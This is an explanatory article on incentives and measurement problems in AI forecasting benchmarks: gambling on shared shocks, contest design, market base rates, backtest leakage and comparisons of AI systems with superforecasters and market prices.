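Kupyn estimated his chance of winning as the probability that his predictions were right, divided by how many competitors had made similar ones. We can apply this to the war example. If *m* rivals already say 0, joining them gives an entrant a 95% chance of being in the winning group, and a 1/(*m* + 1) chance of coming out on top of it. Standing alone above them gives a 5% chance of winning outright. For a shock with probability *q*, standing alone is better when

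*m* > 1/*q* − 2.

With a 5% risk, that takes more than 18 rivals at 0. With a 20% risk, it takes more than three.

If every rival forecasts 0%, a forecaster who honestly believes the risk is 5% can win the rounds with a war without exaggerating. Exaggerating helps when some rivals also forecast above 0%, because the highest forecast then wins those rounds.

The right gamble also depends on how far an entrant trails on the other questions. Against rivals who said 5% to all 100 questions, saying 0% gains only 0.25 points in total if there is no war, while saying 100% gains about 90 points if war comes. An entrant who trails by a tenth of a point can therefore overtake by saying 0% if there is no war, but one who trails by a whole point can overtake only if war comes.

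A forecaster who is well ahead has the opposite problem. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that she can gain by moving her forecasts towards her rivals', even when there are very many questions. In one case, she knows which answer to each question is 90% likely, while her rivals know nothing and say 50%. If she says 90%, she loses when more than 30% of the questions go the unlikely way, but if she says 70%, she loses only when more than 40% do.

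The gain in that case is trivial, since with 32 questions an honest leader would already win more than 99.9% of the time. It could be larger with a shared shock. A leader who thinks the war has a 20% chance of happening can protect her lead completely by forecasting 0 if all her rivals do.

### How much of this happens?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who finished eighth in the same contest, also had winning in mind, as Kupyn did. He wrote on his entry that he was being deliberately overconfident because he cared only about his chance of doing very well. One of the two entrants who shared third place had put more weight than most on "business as usual" and credited this for the result, though that may have been an honest opinion rather than a tactic. The top entries on one leaderboard therefore included both a bet on upheaval and a lean towards the status quo.

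Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, used simulations to estimate how much forecasters can gain by answering dishonestly. One simulated tournament had ten independent yes-or-no questions and 35 entrants. Five skilled forecasters changed their answer on the question closest to 50% to either 0 or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, they were the most likely to reach the top five. The skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely, behind even the unskilled ones, whose larger errors were sometimes lucky.

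They also simulated questions that ask for a distribution over a number. A perfect forecaster facing 30 rivals on five such questions reached the top three 13.5% of the time with honest answers and 17.3% of the time when it distorted two of them. The benefit of distorting one answer fell sharply once there were more than about ten questions. That is reassuring for benchmarks with hundreds of questions, but only if the questions are independent, as they were in these simulations.

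Sempere and Lawsen also found an incentive, unrelated to ranking, to exaggerate risks. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting platform, averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves to no. If the event happens, the first two weeks' forecasts make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they count for only 2/52 of it. The best forecast for those two weeks is therefore 74%. Multiplying the score by the share of the planned period that had passed would make the rule proper again, but questions that resolve early would then count for less.

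Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI systems gamble on purpose, and note that models are not very consistent from one question to the next. That inconsistency would make the gamble hard to carry out, because it requires the same assumption about the war or election in every answer.

However, selecting by score can produce the same winner even if no developer intends it, just as it can lead an honest developer to keep the worse of two prompts. If 20 developers enter bots with different biases about the risk of war, the bot whose bias happened to suit the period will tend to come top. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes a broader version of this problem in language model leaderboards, where ranking noisy scores rewards luck as well as ability, so the winner's score is usually too high.

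Small differences can decide the order when the leading systems are similar. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models gave probabilities for a home win, a draw or an away win in 104 football matches. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.943, and none of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant. These results aren't evidence of gambling, because football results don't depend on one shock. But among models this closely matched, even the 0.0025 gained by ignoring a 5% risk could change the ranking.

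### What would remove the incentive?

Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods. The forecast dates must also be far apart, or the same unresolved election could affect every period. If each period has an independent 5% chance of a war, the chance that the entrant who always says 0 still leads on total score takes 14 periods to fall below half. At three periods a year, that is nearly five years, by which time most of the AI models tested would be obsolete.

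Metaculus runs separate seasons, but each has its own prizes, so a forecaster who gambles gets a new chance every time. Its model leaderboard pools questions over a longer time, though it counts only forecasts made within a year of a model's first forecast. After three seasons, always forecasting 0 would still be ahead 86% of the time. The shared prompt at least stops developers from tuning their own prompts to gamble. The risk is greatest in a contest with a single deadline. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), which allows bot accounts, bases its rankings and $10,000 in prizes on the forecasts standing on 17 January.

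Paleka and colleagues also suggest reporting the variance of a forecaster's scores beside the average, as investors do when they adjust returns for risk. This would take little effort, and Metaculus already publishes 95% confidence intervals for its own bots. But past variance can't reveal a shock that hasn't happened yet. In the war example, an entrant who forecasts 0 on all 100 questions scores exactly 0 on each if no war comes, so the measured variance is also 0. Organisers could treat all the questions that depend on the war as one observation, which would at least show how little evidence they have.

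Organisers can also change how they award prizes. If prize money rises in proportion to the score, forecasters again have a reason to maximise their expected score. Sempere and Lawsen propose doing this with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. If the number of tickets rises too slowly with the score, forecasters have little reason to work hard, and if it rises too fast, they again have a reason to gamble. Prizes also can't go below zero, so a forecaster who doesn't expect to win one has nothing to lose by taking a risk.

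Metaculus considered making prizes proportional to total score, according to its *New Tournament Scoring*, but chose a formula that divides the pool by each forecaster's "take". Metaculus' *Introducing Simpler Fairer Tournament Scores* predicts that one person will win 90% or more of the money far less often. The prizes are spread widely, as 29 prize winners answered Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* for the autumn 2025 season.

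This weakens the financial motive to finish first, but an AI company probably gains more from advertising a first place than from a share of the prize money. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous when reputation matters more than money, but anonymity would defeat the purpose of a public ranking of AI models.

Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest in which entrants always have the best chance of winning if they report their honest forecasts. They prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can guarantee this, so theirs is a lottery. Each of *n* entrants starts with a 1/*n* chance of the prize. The organisers score every forecast from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), then raise or lower each entrant's chance by 1/*n* times the gap between that entrant's average score and the average of everyone else's.

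In the war example, the entrant who says 0 has a 4.99% chance of winning this lottery, and an honest forecast would raise it to 5%. The lottery therefore rewards honesty even though all the questions depend on one event. However, it is a very poor way to find the best forecaster, whose chance of winning can never exceed 2/*n*, or 10% with 20 entrants.

A second version holds a separate lottery for each question and awards the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, it almost always picks the best forecaster. But its guarantee of honesty also assumes that the questions are independent. With enough questions about the same war, the entrant who says 0 would again win about 95% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no strictly honest contest can consistently favour the forecaster with the better expected logarithmic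 score, because that score has no lower limit. Organisers would have to use the Brier score or cap the logarithmic one, and either would weaken the penalty for dismissing a rare event.

Frongillo and colleagues allow for some correlation in a different lottery, where an entrant's odds of winning grow exponentially with their total score. With 20 entrants, their formula guarantees a 95% chance of picking someone whose mean squared error is within 0.01 of the best, but it requires 32 million independent questions. If each question is strongly correlated with the others in its block of ten, it requires 100 times as many. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a benchmark with a few hundred questions. ForecastBench, FutureEval and Prophet Arena rank entrants by score, without a lottery.

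Limits on entries address a simpler trick. In the war example, a team with two entries could forecast 0% with one and 100% with the other, and one of them would come first in every round against honest rivals. Witkowski and colleagues describe a 2017 contest on US college basketball, run by the data science platform Kaggle, in which each participant could submit two entries. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, had modelled what his competitors were likely to submit and searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) allows one prize-eligible bot per user. That limit leaves developers less room to experiment, and it can't stop two developers from covering both outcomes together.

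## How does the choice of questions help or hurt forecasts of no change?

A forecaster who gives every question a probability of 0 gets an average Brier score equal to the share of questions that resolve to yes. Question writers largely determine that share. "Will the ceasefire collapse by June?" and "Will the ceasefire last until June?" are about the same thing, but if nothing changes, the first resolves to no and the second to yes.

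### How often the answer is no

Polymarket's website showed that 73.3% of all its resolved markets ended in no and 26.7% in yes, according to Protos' 2026 news article *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found higher yes shares in trading data up to the end of 2025. On Kalshi, 38.1% of resolved markets ended in yes, compared with 40.4% across the three Polymarket categories that Le compared (sports, crypto and politics).

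The share of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus that resolve to yes has changed with events. Dubrawski, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a message from the Covid-19 pandemic in which Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre described "a meta trend that things are happening". Historically, about 30% of these questions had resolved to yes. By his rough count, the share since 1 March was 54%, and 62% for questions about the pandemic.

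The table gives the Brier scores of two forecasters who never look at the details of a question. Always saying 50% would score 0.25.

| Questions | Resolved yes | Always 0 | Always the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, all (website) | 26.7% | 0.267 | 0.196 |
| Polymarket, politics | 30.7% | 0.307 | 0.213 |
| Polymarket, crypto | 44.3% | 0.443 | 0.247 |
| Kalshi, all | 38.1% | 0.381 | 0.236 |
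| Kalshi, politics | 40.2% | 0.402 | 0.240 |
| Kalshi, weather | 24.0% | 0.240 | 0.182 |
| Metaculus, historical | about 30% | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Metaculus, pandemic months | 54% | 0.54 | 0.248 |

Always forecasting 0% does worse than always forecasting 50% in every row except Kalshi's weather markets. Most questions resolve to no, but the majority isn't large enough to make always forecasting 0% a good strategy on these platforms as a whole. That strategy could still do well on a subset of questions about rare events.

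The two Polymarket totals very likely cover different sets of markets. Le's three categories cover about 125,000 of 218,000 resolved markets. If 26.7% of all 218,000 had ended in yes, only about 8% of the markets outside those categories could have done so. The website's figure includes markets from 2026, and perhaps also listings that nobody traded. The data used in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) included about 114,000 untraded listings by March 2026.

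### One event, many noes

Splitting one event into several questions is an easy way to produce noes. For the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket had separate markets for Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and other candidates, and only one of them could resolve to yes. With ten candidates, 10% of the markets resolve to yes. If the platform adds ten candidates with no chance of winning, the share falls to 5%. The average Brier score of a forecaster who knows nothing and gives every candidate an equal chance then improves from 0.09 to 0.0475.

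The number of markets per event varies by topic. In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, the average Polymarket event had 2.4 traded markets, but crypto events averaged 1.2, politics 4.1 and weather 7.8. One sports event had 144. Prophet Arena has about 53 markets per event, so if exactly one market in each event resolved to yes, 98% of all its markets would resolve to no. The true share may be lower, since some events allow more than one market to resolve to yes.

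Kalshi's overall yes share depends even more on which markets are counted. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, report over 7 million markets, of which 87% are parlays, computer-generated bets that several things will all happen. A parlay on three independent coin flips pays out one time in eight. If parlays resolved to yes 10% of the time, including them would cut Kalshi's yes share from 38% to about 14%.

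Half of the 1,000 questions in the first version of ForecastBench were combinations, which paired two other questions and asked for the probability of each possible result: both happen, only the first, only the second, or neither. Exactly one of the four comes true, so 25% of these forecasts resolve to yes whatever happens.

### Deadlines, thresholds and topics

Short deadlines make most dramatic events very unlikely. Suppose a war has a steady 2% chance of starting each year. Its chance of starting within 30 days is 1 − 0.98^(30/365), or about 0.17%. The chance is about 0.04% within seven days and 18% within ten years. ForecastBench's dataset questions have deadlines ranging from seven days to ten years, but the first results covered only deadlines of up to 180 days.

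For this war, the expected Brier penalty for saying 0 is about 12,000 times as large over ten years as over 30 days. Under the two-standard-error test used earlier for the 2% war, showing that the honest forecaster was better would take nearly 10,000 independent 30-day questions or about 70 ten-year questions.

This applies to events that could happen at any time. A short deadline doesn't make an upset less likely in next week's election, and it makes yes more likely when the question is whether a record will still stand at the deadline. The risk of war isn't steady either, since it can rise sharply within weeks.

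With dataset questions, the threshold in the template matters as much as the deadline. Karger and colleagues give the example of whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% from this month's figure. The chance of a yes depends on how much the figure normally varies. If a country averages 100 protests a month with a standard deviation of 10, and there is no trend, the answer is yes about 25% of the time. If it averages five a month and the protests occur independently, the answer is yes about 44% of the time, because going from five to six is a 20% rise. If the threshold were a doubling instead, the answer for the country with 100 protests would almost never be yes.

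Questions of this type dominated the early ForecastBench pool. Of the 6,402 questions left after the organisers removed low-quality ones, 3,220 came from ACLED, the conflict database. Paleka and colleagues cite this as evidence that the benchmark is heavily skewed towards security and defence. However, the organisers aimed to sample the same number of questions from each of nine sources, five of them datasets, and they gave dataset and market questions equal weight in the overall score. ACLED's share of that score should therefore have been closer to a tenth than a half.

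Market questions are skewed too, toward the topics each platform's users prefer. Sport made up 468 of the 914 Polymarket questions in the pool, but only 18 of the 722 from Metaculus. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that political markets were 4% of Polymarket's markets but 36% of its trading volume. A benchmark that picks the most heavily traded questions will therefore contain much more politics than one that picks at random. In Le's data, Polymarket politics questions were less likely to resolve to yes than crypto or sports questions.

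### Events that nobody asks about

A question needs an outcome that somebody can check, and a question generated from a template also needs an existing data series. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the most important questions have no such series, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years. People can still write these questions by hand for a forecasting platform, but ForecastBench prefers market questions with a lot of active trading. An unprecedented event that few people have thought of is unlikely to have either a data series or an active market, although researchers can include as many rare events as they like in simulated worlds.

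Leaving out questions about unprecedented events probably lowers the share of questions that resolve no, since most such events don't happen in any given year. But it also removes the questions on which a status-quo forecast could be most badly wrong. For example, a forecaster who would have dismissed an engineered pandemic isn't penalized if the benchmark has no question about one.

Question writers also tend to ask about things that already seem possible. They are much more likely to ask about war between countries whose armies are on alert than about whether Portugal will invade Spain this year. The events in forecasting questions are therefore more likely than similar events in general, and a historical base rate can be far too low. Suppose wars between neighbours start in 0.1% of years, but people only write a question once the risk has reached 5%. A forecaster who relies on the historical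 rate will be too low by a factor of at least 50. The right base rate is the share of similar questions that resolved yes, which is harder to find.

### Questions chosen after the fact

ForecastBench uses questions about future events, but waiting for the answers is slow, so many researchers use backtests. They give a model information only up to some past date and ask it about later events whose outcomes they already know. The way they collect these questions can result in more questions whose correct answer is yes.

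One method is to have a language model write questions from news articles, which mostly report things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found that a set Dai and colleagues had generated from daily news included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would ask that unless somebody had found one. They judged over 90% of the set to be too specific in this way, though they admit this judgment is subjective. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly.

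Dai and colleagues tried to balance the set by adding slightly altered copies of questions, worded to resolve the opposite way. This can bring the share of yes answers close to half, but they are still questions that nobody would have asked in advance.

Generating questions from news can also leave out cases of change. If a company shuts down in early 2025, journalists stop writing about it, so a question generator is unlikely to ask about its revenue later that year. The correct answer would have been zero, so a persistence forecast would have been badly wrong.

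Keeping only the questions that have resolved causes another problem. Suppose 1,000 questions have a one-year deadline and 1,000 have a ten-year deadline, and each is about an event with a 2% chance per year. After a year, we expect 20 yeses and 980 noes from the first group. We expect only 20 yeses from the second, because those questions can't resolve no until the deadline. Of the 1,020 resolved questions, 3.9% are yeses, nearly twice the true yearly rate.

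An early answer can also be a no. If someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, the only possible answer by 2025 was no, since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Whether yes or no, the early answer means something changed, so selecting questions that resolved early works against persistence forecasts.

Backtesting on questions that have already resolved leaks answers. A question about whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036 could only have resolved already if the answer was yes, so a model can infer the answer from being in a backtest. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way. In a dataset from Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

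These percentages are large compared with the usual differences between forecasters' scores. If all of the 3.8% were yeses, they would add 0.038 to the average Brier score of someone who always forecasts 0. In ForecastBench's first results, the gap between superforecasters and the best AI model was 0.026.

As a remedy, Paleka and colleagues propose keeping only questions for which researchers could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers. In practice, this usually means waiting until the deadline has passed. ForecastBench gives unresolved market questions provisional scores, which keeps questions that are slow to resolve "no" in the sample but rewards forecasters for copying the market price.

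### A bot that bets on nothing happening

On 12 April 2026, Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, published the code for a trading bot called Nothing Ever Happens. It buys "no" on Polymarket's non-sports markets, on the grounds that about 73% of all the platform's markets resolve to "no".

There is little evidence of how the bot performed. Crispin warned followers not to expect profits and posted a screenshot of a $2,859 portfolio, mostly as a demonstration. According to the Protos headline, Crispin keeps losing money, but the article doesn't give a figure for the losses. On Hacker News, Crispin wrote that the bot has "zero risk management" and is "essentially a meme".

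The reasoning behind the bot fails because a high share of "no" outcomes is profitable only if "no" contracts are underpriced. A "no" contract pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, so the average profit in dollars is the share of purchased contracts that win minus the average price. A bot that pays 75 cents per contract and wins 73.3% of the time loses an average of 1.7 cents per contract. Crispin recognised that the bot had to buy below 73 cents and set a ceiling of 65 cents.

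The bot may not win 73.3% of the time, because the markets it buys in aren't typical. If it did, it would make at least 8 cents per contract at that ceiling. But "no" costs 50 to 65 cents only when traders think yes has a 35–50% chance. If they're right, the bot wins 50–65% of the time and breaks even before fees. The 73.3% average also includes markets where the event was obviously not going to happen and "no" was never that cheap.

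Bartlett and O'Hara compared two kinds of Kalshi market. "Single-name" markets are about one person or company (for example, whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the Super Bowl). "Broad-based" markets are about things like inflation or share indices. Weighted by number of trades, 30.9% of single-name markets and 38.4% of broad-based markets settled as yes, so no was the more common outcome in both.

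The gambling news site InGame points out in an article on the study that prices in the broad-based markets largely allowed for this. In single-name markets, contracts priced at around 46 cents settled as "yes" only 21% of the time. Traders who accepted a quoted price in these markets bought "yes" in 60.2% of trades. Those who had posted the quotes made an average of 1.91 cents per contract, against 0.82 cents in broad-based markets, so a bot that posted offers to sell "yes" in markets on celebrities might well have made money.

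Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) found in *Makers and Takers* that low-priced contracts on Kalshi win far too rarely for buyers to break even after fees, while high-priced ones earn a small profit. This favourite-longshot bias differs from a bias towards yes, because a low-priced contract can also be a "no", such as a bet that a strong favourite will lose.

Even this bias can depend on whether researchers average over markets or over events. On Polymarket, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that purchases below 10 cents lost 6.3% on average when every market had equal weight. When they grouped related markets into events and gave every event equal weight, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Longshots had lower returns in events with many markets, and those events dominate an average over markets. A benchmark that counts every market separately has the same problem, because an election with one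 market for each of 30 candidates can affect the score as much as 30 markets about unrelated wars.

The bias also varies by topic. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before closing, Le's estimated slope implies that a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of about 2%. A forecaster who went lower than the market there would deserve a better score for correcting an error in the price. In weather markets within two days of closing, prices tend to be too extreme, so going lower on an unlikely outcome would make the forecast worse.

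Polymarket also sells bets that nothing on a list of unlikely events will happen. Its 2026 list includes a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and an American acquisition of Greenland, and traders priced "nothing" at 56%. Ten independent events with a 5.6% chance each would justify that price. A forecaster who gave all ten a 0% chance would usually be right on at least nine, but there would be a 44% chance that at least one happened. At least one listed event did happen on two of Polymarket's other lists.

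### What a benchmark should publish

Paleka and colleagues warn that Brier scores aren't comparable between question sets with different base rates. Suppose an AI system has an average score of 0.12. If 26.7% of the questions resolved to yes, as on Polymarket, forecasting the base rate on every question would score 0.196, so the system's skill score is 39%. If 10% resolved to yes, the system did worse than forecasting 10% on every question, which would score 0.09.

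A benchmark should publish the share of questions that resolved yes, broken down by source, topic and deadline, next to its scores. For template questions, it should also give the threshold and the share of yeses for each template. It should report how a forecaster would have scored on the same questions by always answering 0, using the base rate, assuming nothing changes, or copying the market price. The base rate should come from earlier questions, since nobody knows in advance how many of the current ones will resolve yes.

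A benchmark's organisers should also publish the number of separate events behind its questions. For rare events, they could report how many questions the crowd put below 5%, and how many of those resolved to yes. If none did, the benchmark has not yet tested whether a system can anticipate a rare event. Finally, the organisers should state whether they chose the questions before the outcomes were known, and how they handled questions that hadn't resolved.

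Outsiders can already calculate most of these figures, because ForecastBench releases its questions, their resolutions, and the forecasts made by AI models and people.

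## How much do leading AI forecasters add to base rates and market prices?

An AI forecaster that does useful analysis should be more accurate than one that simply gives every question the base rate or copies the market price. Leading AI systems beat the base rate, and on ordinary questions they are now about as accurate as skilled human forecasters, but it is much less clear that any of them beats the market price.

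### Two ways to measure an advantage

The skill score introduced earlier depends on the ratio of two Brier scores. It is 0 for a forecaster who does as well as the reference forecast and negative for one who does worse.

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses an "Alpha Score", which is the Brier score of the market price minus the forecaster's own Brier score. If the market price of an event is 60%, a forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the forecaster's Alpha Score is 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Anyone who submits the market price scores 0.

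The market price is much harder to beat than the base rate because it already reflects what traders know about the question. Small advantages over the price are also hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a forecaster who is truly better than the price by 0.02 needs about 350 resolved forecasts for an 80% chance of showing it, and one who is better by 0.01 needs about four times as many.

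### AI models against the base rate

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The models received only the question, without news or market prices. On the questions that resolved after June 2025, always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216, which implies about 32% resolved to yes.

| Model | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
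|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −8% |

The four Claude models did significantly better than the base rate, but only slightly. The larger Qwen model was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one was significantly worse. Even the weakest model did much better than a forecaster who always said 0, who would have scored about 0.32.

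Sonnet 4.6's training data ran until January 2026, so it may include some of the outcomes. But leaked answers can't explain the main result, because Opus 4.1 had the best score of the six and its training data ended in March 2025, before any of these questions resolved.

The study probably understates what AI can do now, because the Claude models are about a year old and the Qwen models are more than two years old. None of them had internet access, which Li and colleagues acknowledge would probably help. The researchers also didn't compare the models' forecasts with Polymarket's prices.

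The results by topic are too noisy to support many conclusions about wars and coups. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. Four or five confident mistakes would be enough to cause that gap.

### How ForecastBench calculates its index

Entrants on ForecastBench answer different questions at different times, so their raw Brier scores aren't comparable. A forecaster who answered easy questions would get a better score than an equally skilled one who answered hard questions. The organisers therefore adjust the scores for question difficulty.

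For market questions on the main leaderboard, a question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. The organisers subtract this from the forecaster's squared error and average the differences. They then add the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers estimate their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

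The last step converts the result to the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Dominus reports that the superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market. The difference is −0.0173, and adding 0.0769 gives an adjusted score of 0.0596. Its square root is 0.244, so their index is 75.6. Measured by skill score, they beat the market by about 17%.

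Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds chose the square root in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people find squared probabilities intuitive. A forecaster who gives 75.6% to every event that happens and 24.4% to every event that doesn't has an index of 75.6. The index is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

The Forecasting Research Institute also mistakenly described the index as strictly proper, and accepted a correction after a reader objected. On a single question, the index is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so forecasters can improve their expected score by rounding small risks down to zero. The error doesn't affect the order of the leaderboard.

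ForecastBench also has dummy entries, which give every question the same answer. An entry that always answers 50% gets an index of 50, and one that always answers 0% gets 45 if 30% of the questions resolve to yes. The entry that always answers 0% would match the superforecasters' 75.6 if only 6% of the questions resolved to yes.

Index scores from different months can't be compared. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to a 37% rise in the average difficulty of the question pool.

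### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench's overall score. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model produce a final answer from their reasoning.

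For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if that hypothesis is true. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above 0.05, the threshold below which researchers usually call a difference statistically significant.

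Small samples can produce high p-values even when there is a real difference, so a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally good. The human sample here is small. It consists of 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and their 57 resolved market questions count for half of their overall score. The institute says the confidence intervals overlap substantially and the statistical link to the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It thinks the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

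Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute considers this significant because market questions often require judgement about one-off events, while dataset questions favour anyone who can look up a lot of data quickly. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes nearly all of this. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but several of its objections are sound. AI developers can keep improving their systems, while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, and experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record,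 are also closer to dataset questions.

Good Judgment said in an earlier critique that there were about eight superforecasters per question on average, compared with at least 16 in its own commercial work.

Bastani and colleagues compare a single AI system with the median of a group of superforecasters. This favours the humans because, as one reader pointed out, a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The human benchmark is therefore probably better than a typical superforecaster but worse than a team of them working normally.

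The new superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 should settle some of this, but no results were public by early December. Alexander wrote on 19 November that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but for ForecastBench he still linked to the July announcement as evidence.

### How much of the score comes from the price?

ForecastBench shows entrants a market price for each market question, but that price is ten days old by the time forecasts are due. Dominus used 423,396 resolved market forecasts to check whether anyone improved on it. Submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.93 on the index in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher and Cassi's system scored 5.67 points higher, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than 70.93.

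ForecastBench runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. Adding the price raised the median to 68.1, but the models would have scored higher by repeating the price. So when these models, which had no search tools, adjusted the price, they tended to make the forecast worse.

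Dominus also ran a significance test on each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters were significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, and neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The correction is needed because some forecasters will look good by luck. About 90 entries scored close enough to the market that they may have had no true advantage over it. Two entries appeared to beat the market, which is about as many as we would expect if none of the 90 had a true advantage.

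Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for these two are still worth reporting, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human comparison group from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the Forecasting Research Institute named in July because it already topped the same leaderboard.

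The failure to find a winner is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Dominus used too few random resamples for any entry to have a p-value below 0.0005. An entry needed a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction alone, so even a flawless forecaster would have failed unless several others did equally well.

Some of the 442 may have matched or even beaten the market price they saw in the prompt. Dominus's test, like ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, uses the later price on the due date, which had a Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the price in the prompt. An entrant who copied the price in the prompt would therefore be expected to lose to the market in this test.

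### Resemblance is not proof of copying

Many entries stay very close to the market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation with the price above 0.95, and nine of those were above 0.99. One anonymous entry, "red-lizard", was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts.

Some of this agreement would occur even if no system copied the market price. Half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1, often because the answer was almost settled. If an event is nearly impossible, two competent forecasters working independently will both say about 1%. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so nobody can tell from the forecasts alone whether a system copied the displayed price, looked up a newer one or reached a similar answer on its own.

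The superforecasters had the prices as well. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

More direct evidence comes from a Financial Times test, described by Good Judgment, that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did about as well as the market. According to its written explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The system clearly used prices, but this is evidence from one system on one kind of question.

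Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's probability was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score by only 0.0064. Under the logarithmic score, a 100% forecast would have received an infinite penalty if the cut had not happened.

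A forecaster whose only job is to be accurate can reasonably use the market price. But a good record built on prices doesn't show that the system could forecast well without them, which is a problem for anyone who wants a forecast on a question that has no market.

### Bots against professionals on the same questions

FutureEval's professionals and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the comparison does not rely on old human forecasts. Metaculus combines the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on other questions and compares the result with the combined forecast of ten professionals.

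On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means the bots gave that outcome about 82% as much probability as the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it 99.7% as much.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
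| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

Wilson reported the summer result on 1 December 2026. Its p-value of 0.935 implies the interval in the last row. The professionals were ahead in every season, but their lead in 2026 was too small to distinguish from luck. The interval is wide enough that either side could have a real advantage.

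Individual professionals have done better against bots than the team scores suggest. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. A bot team's score also depends on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

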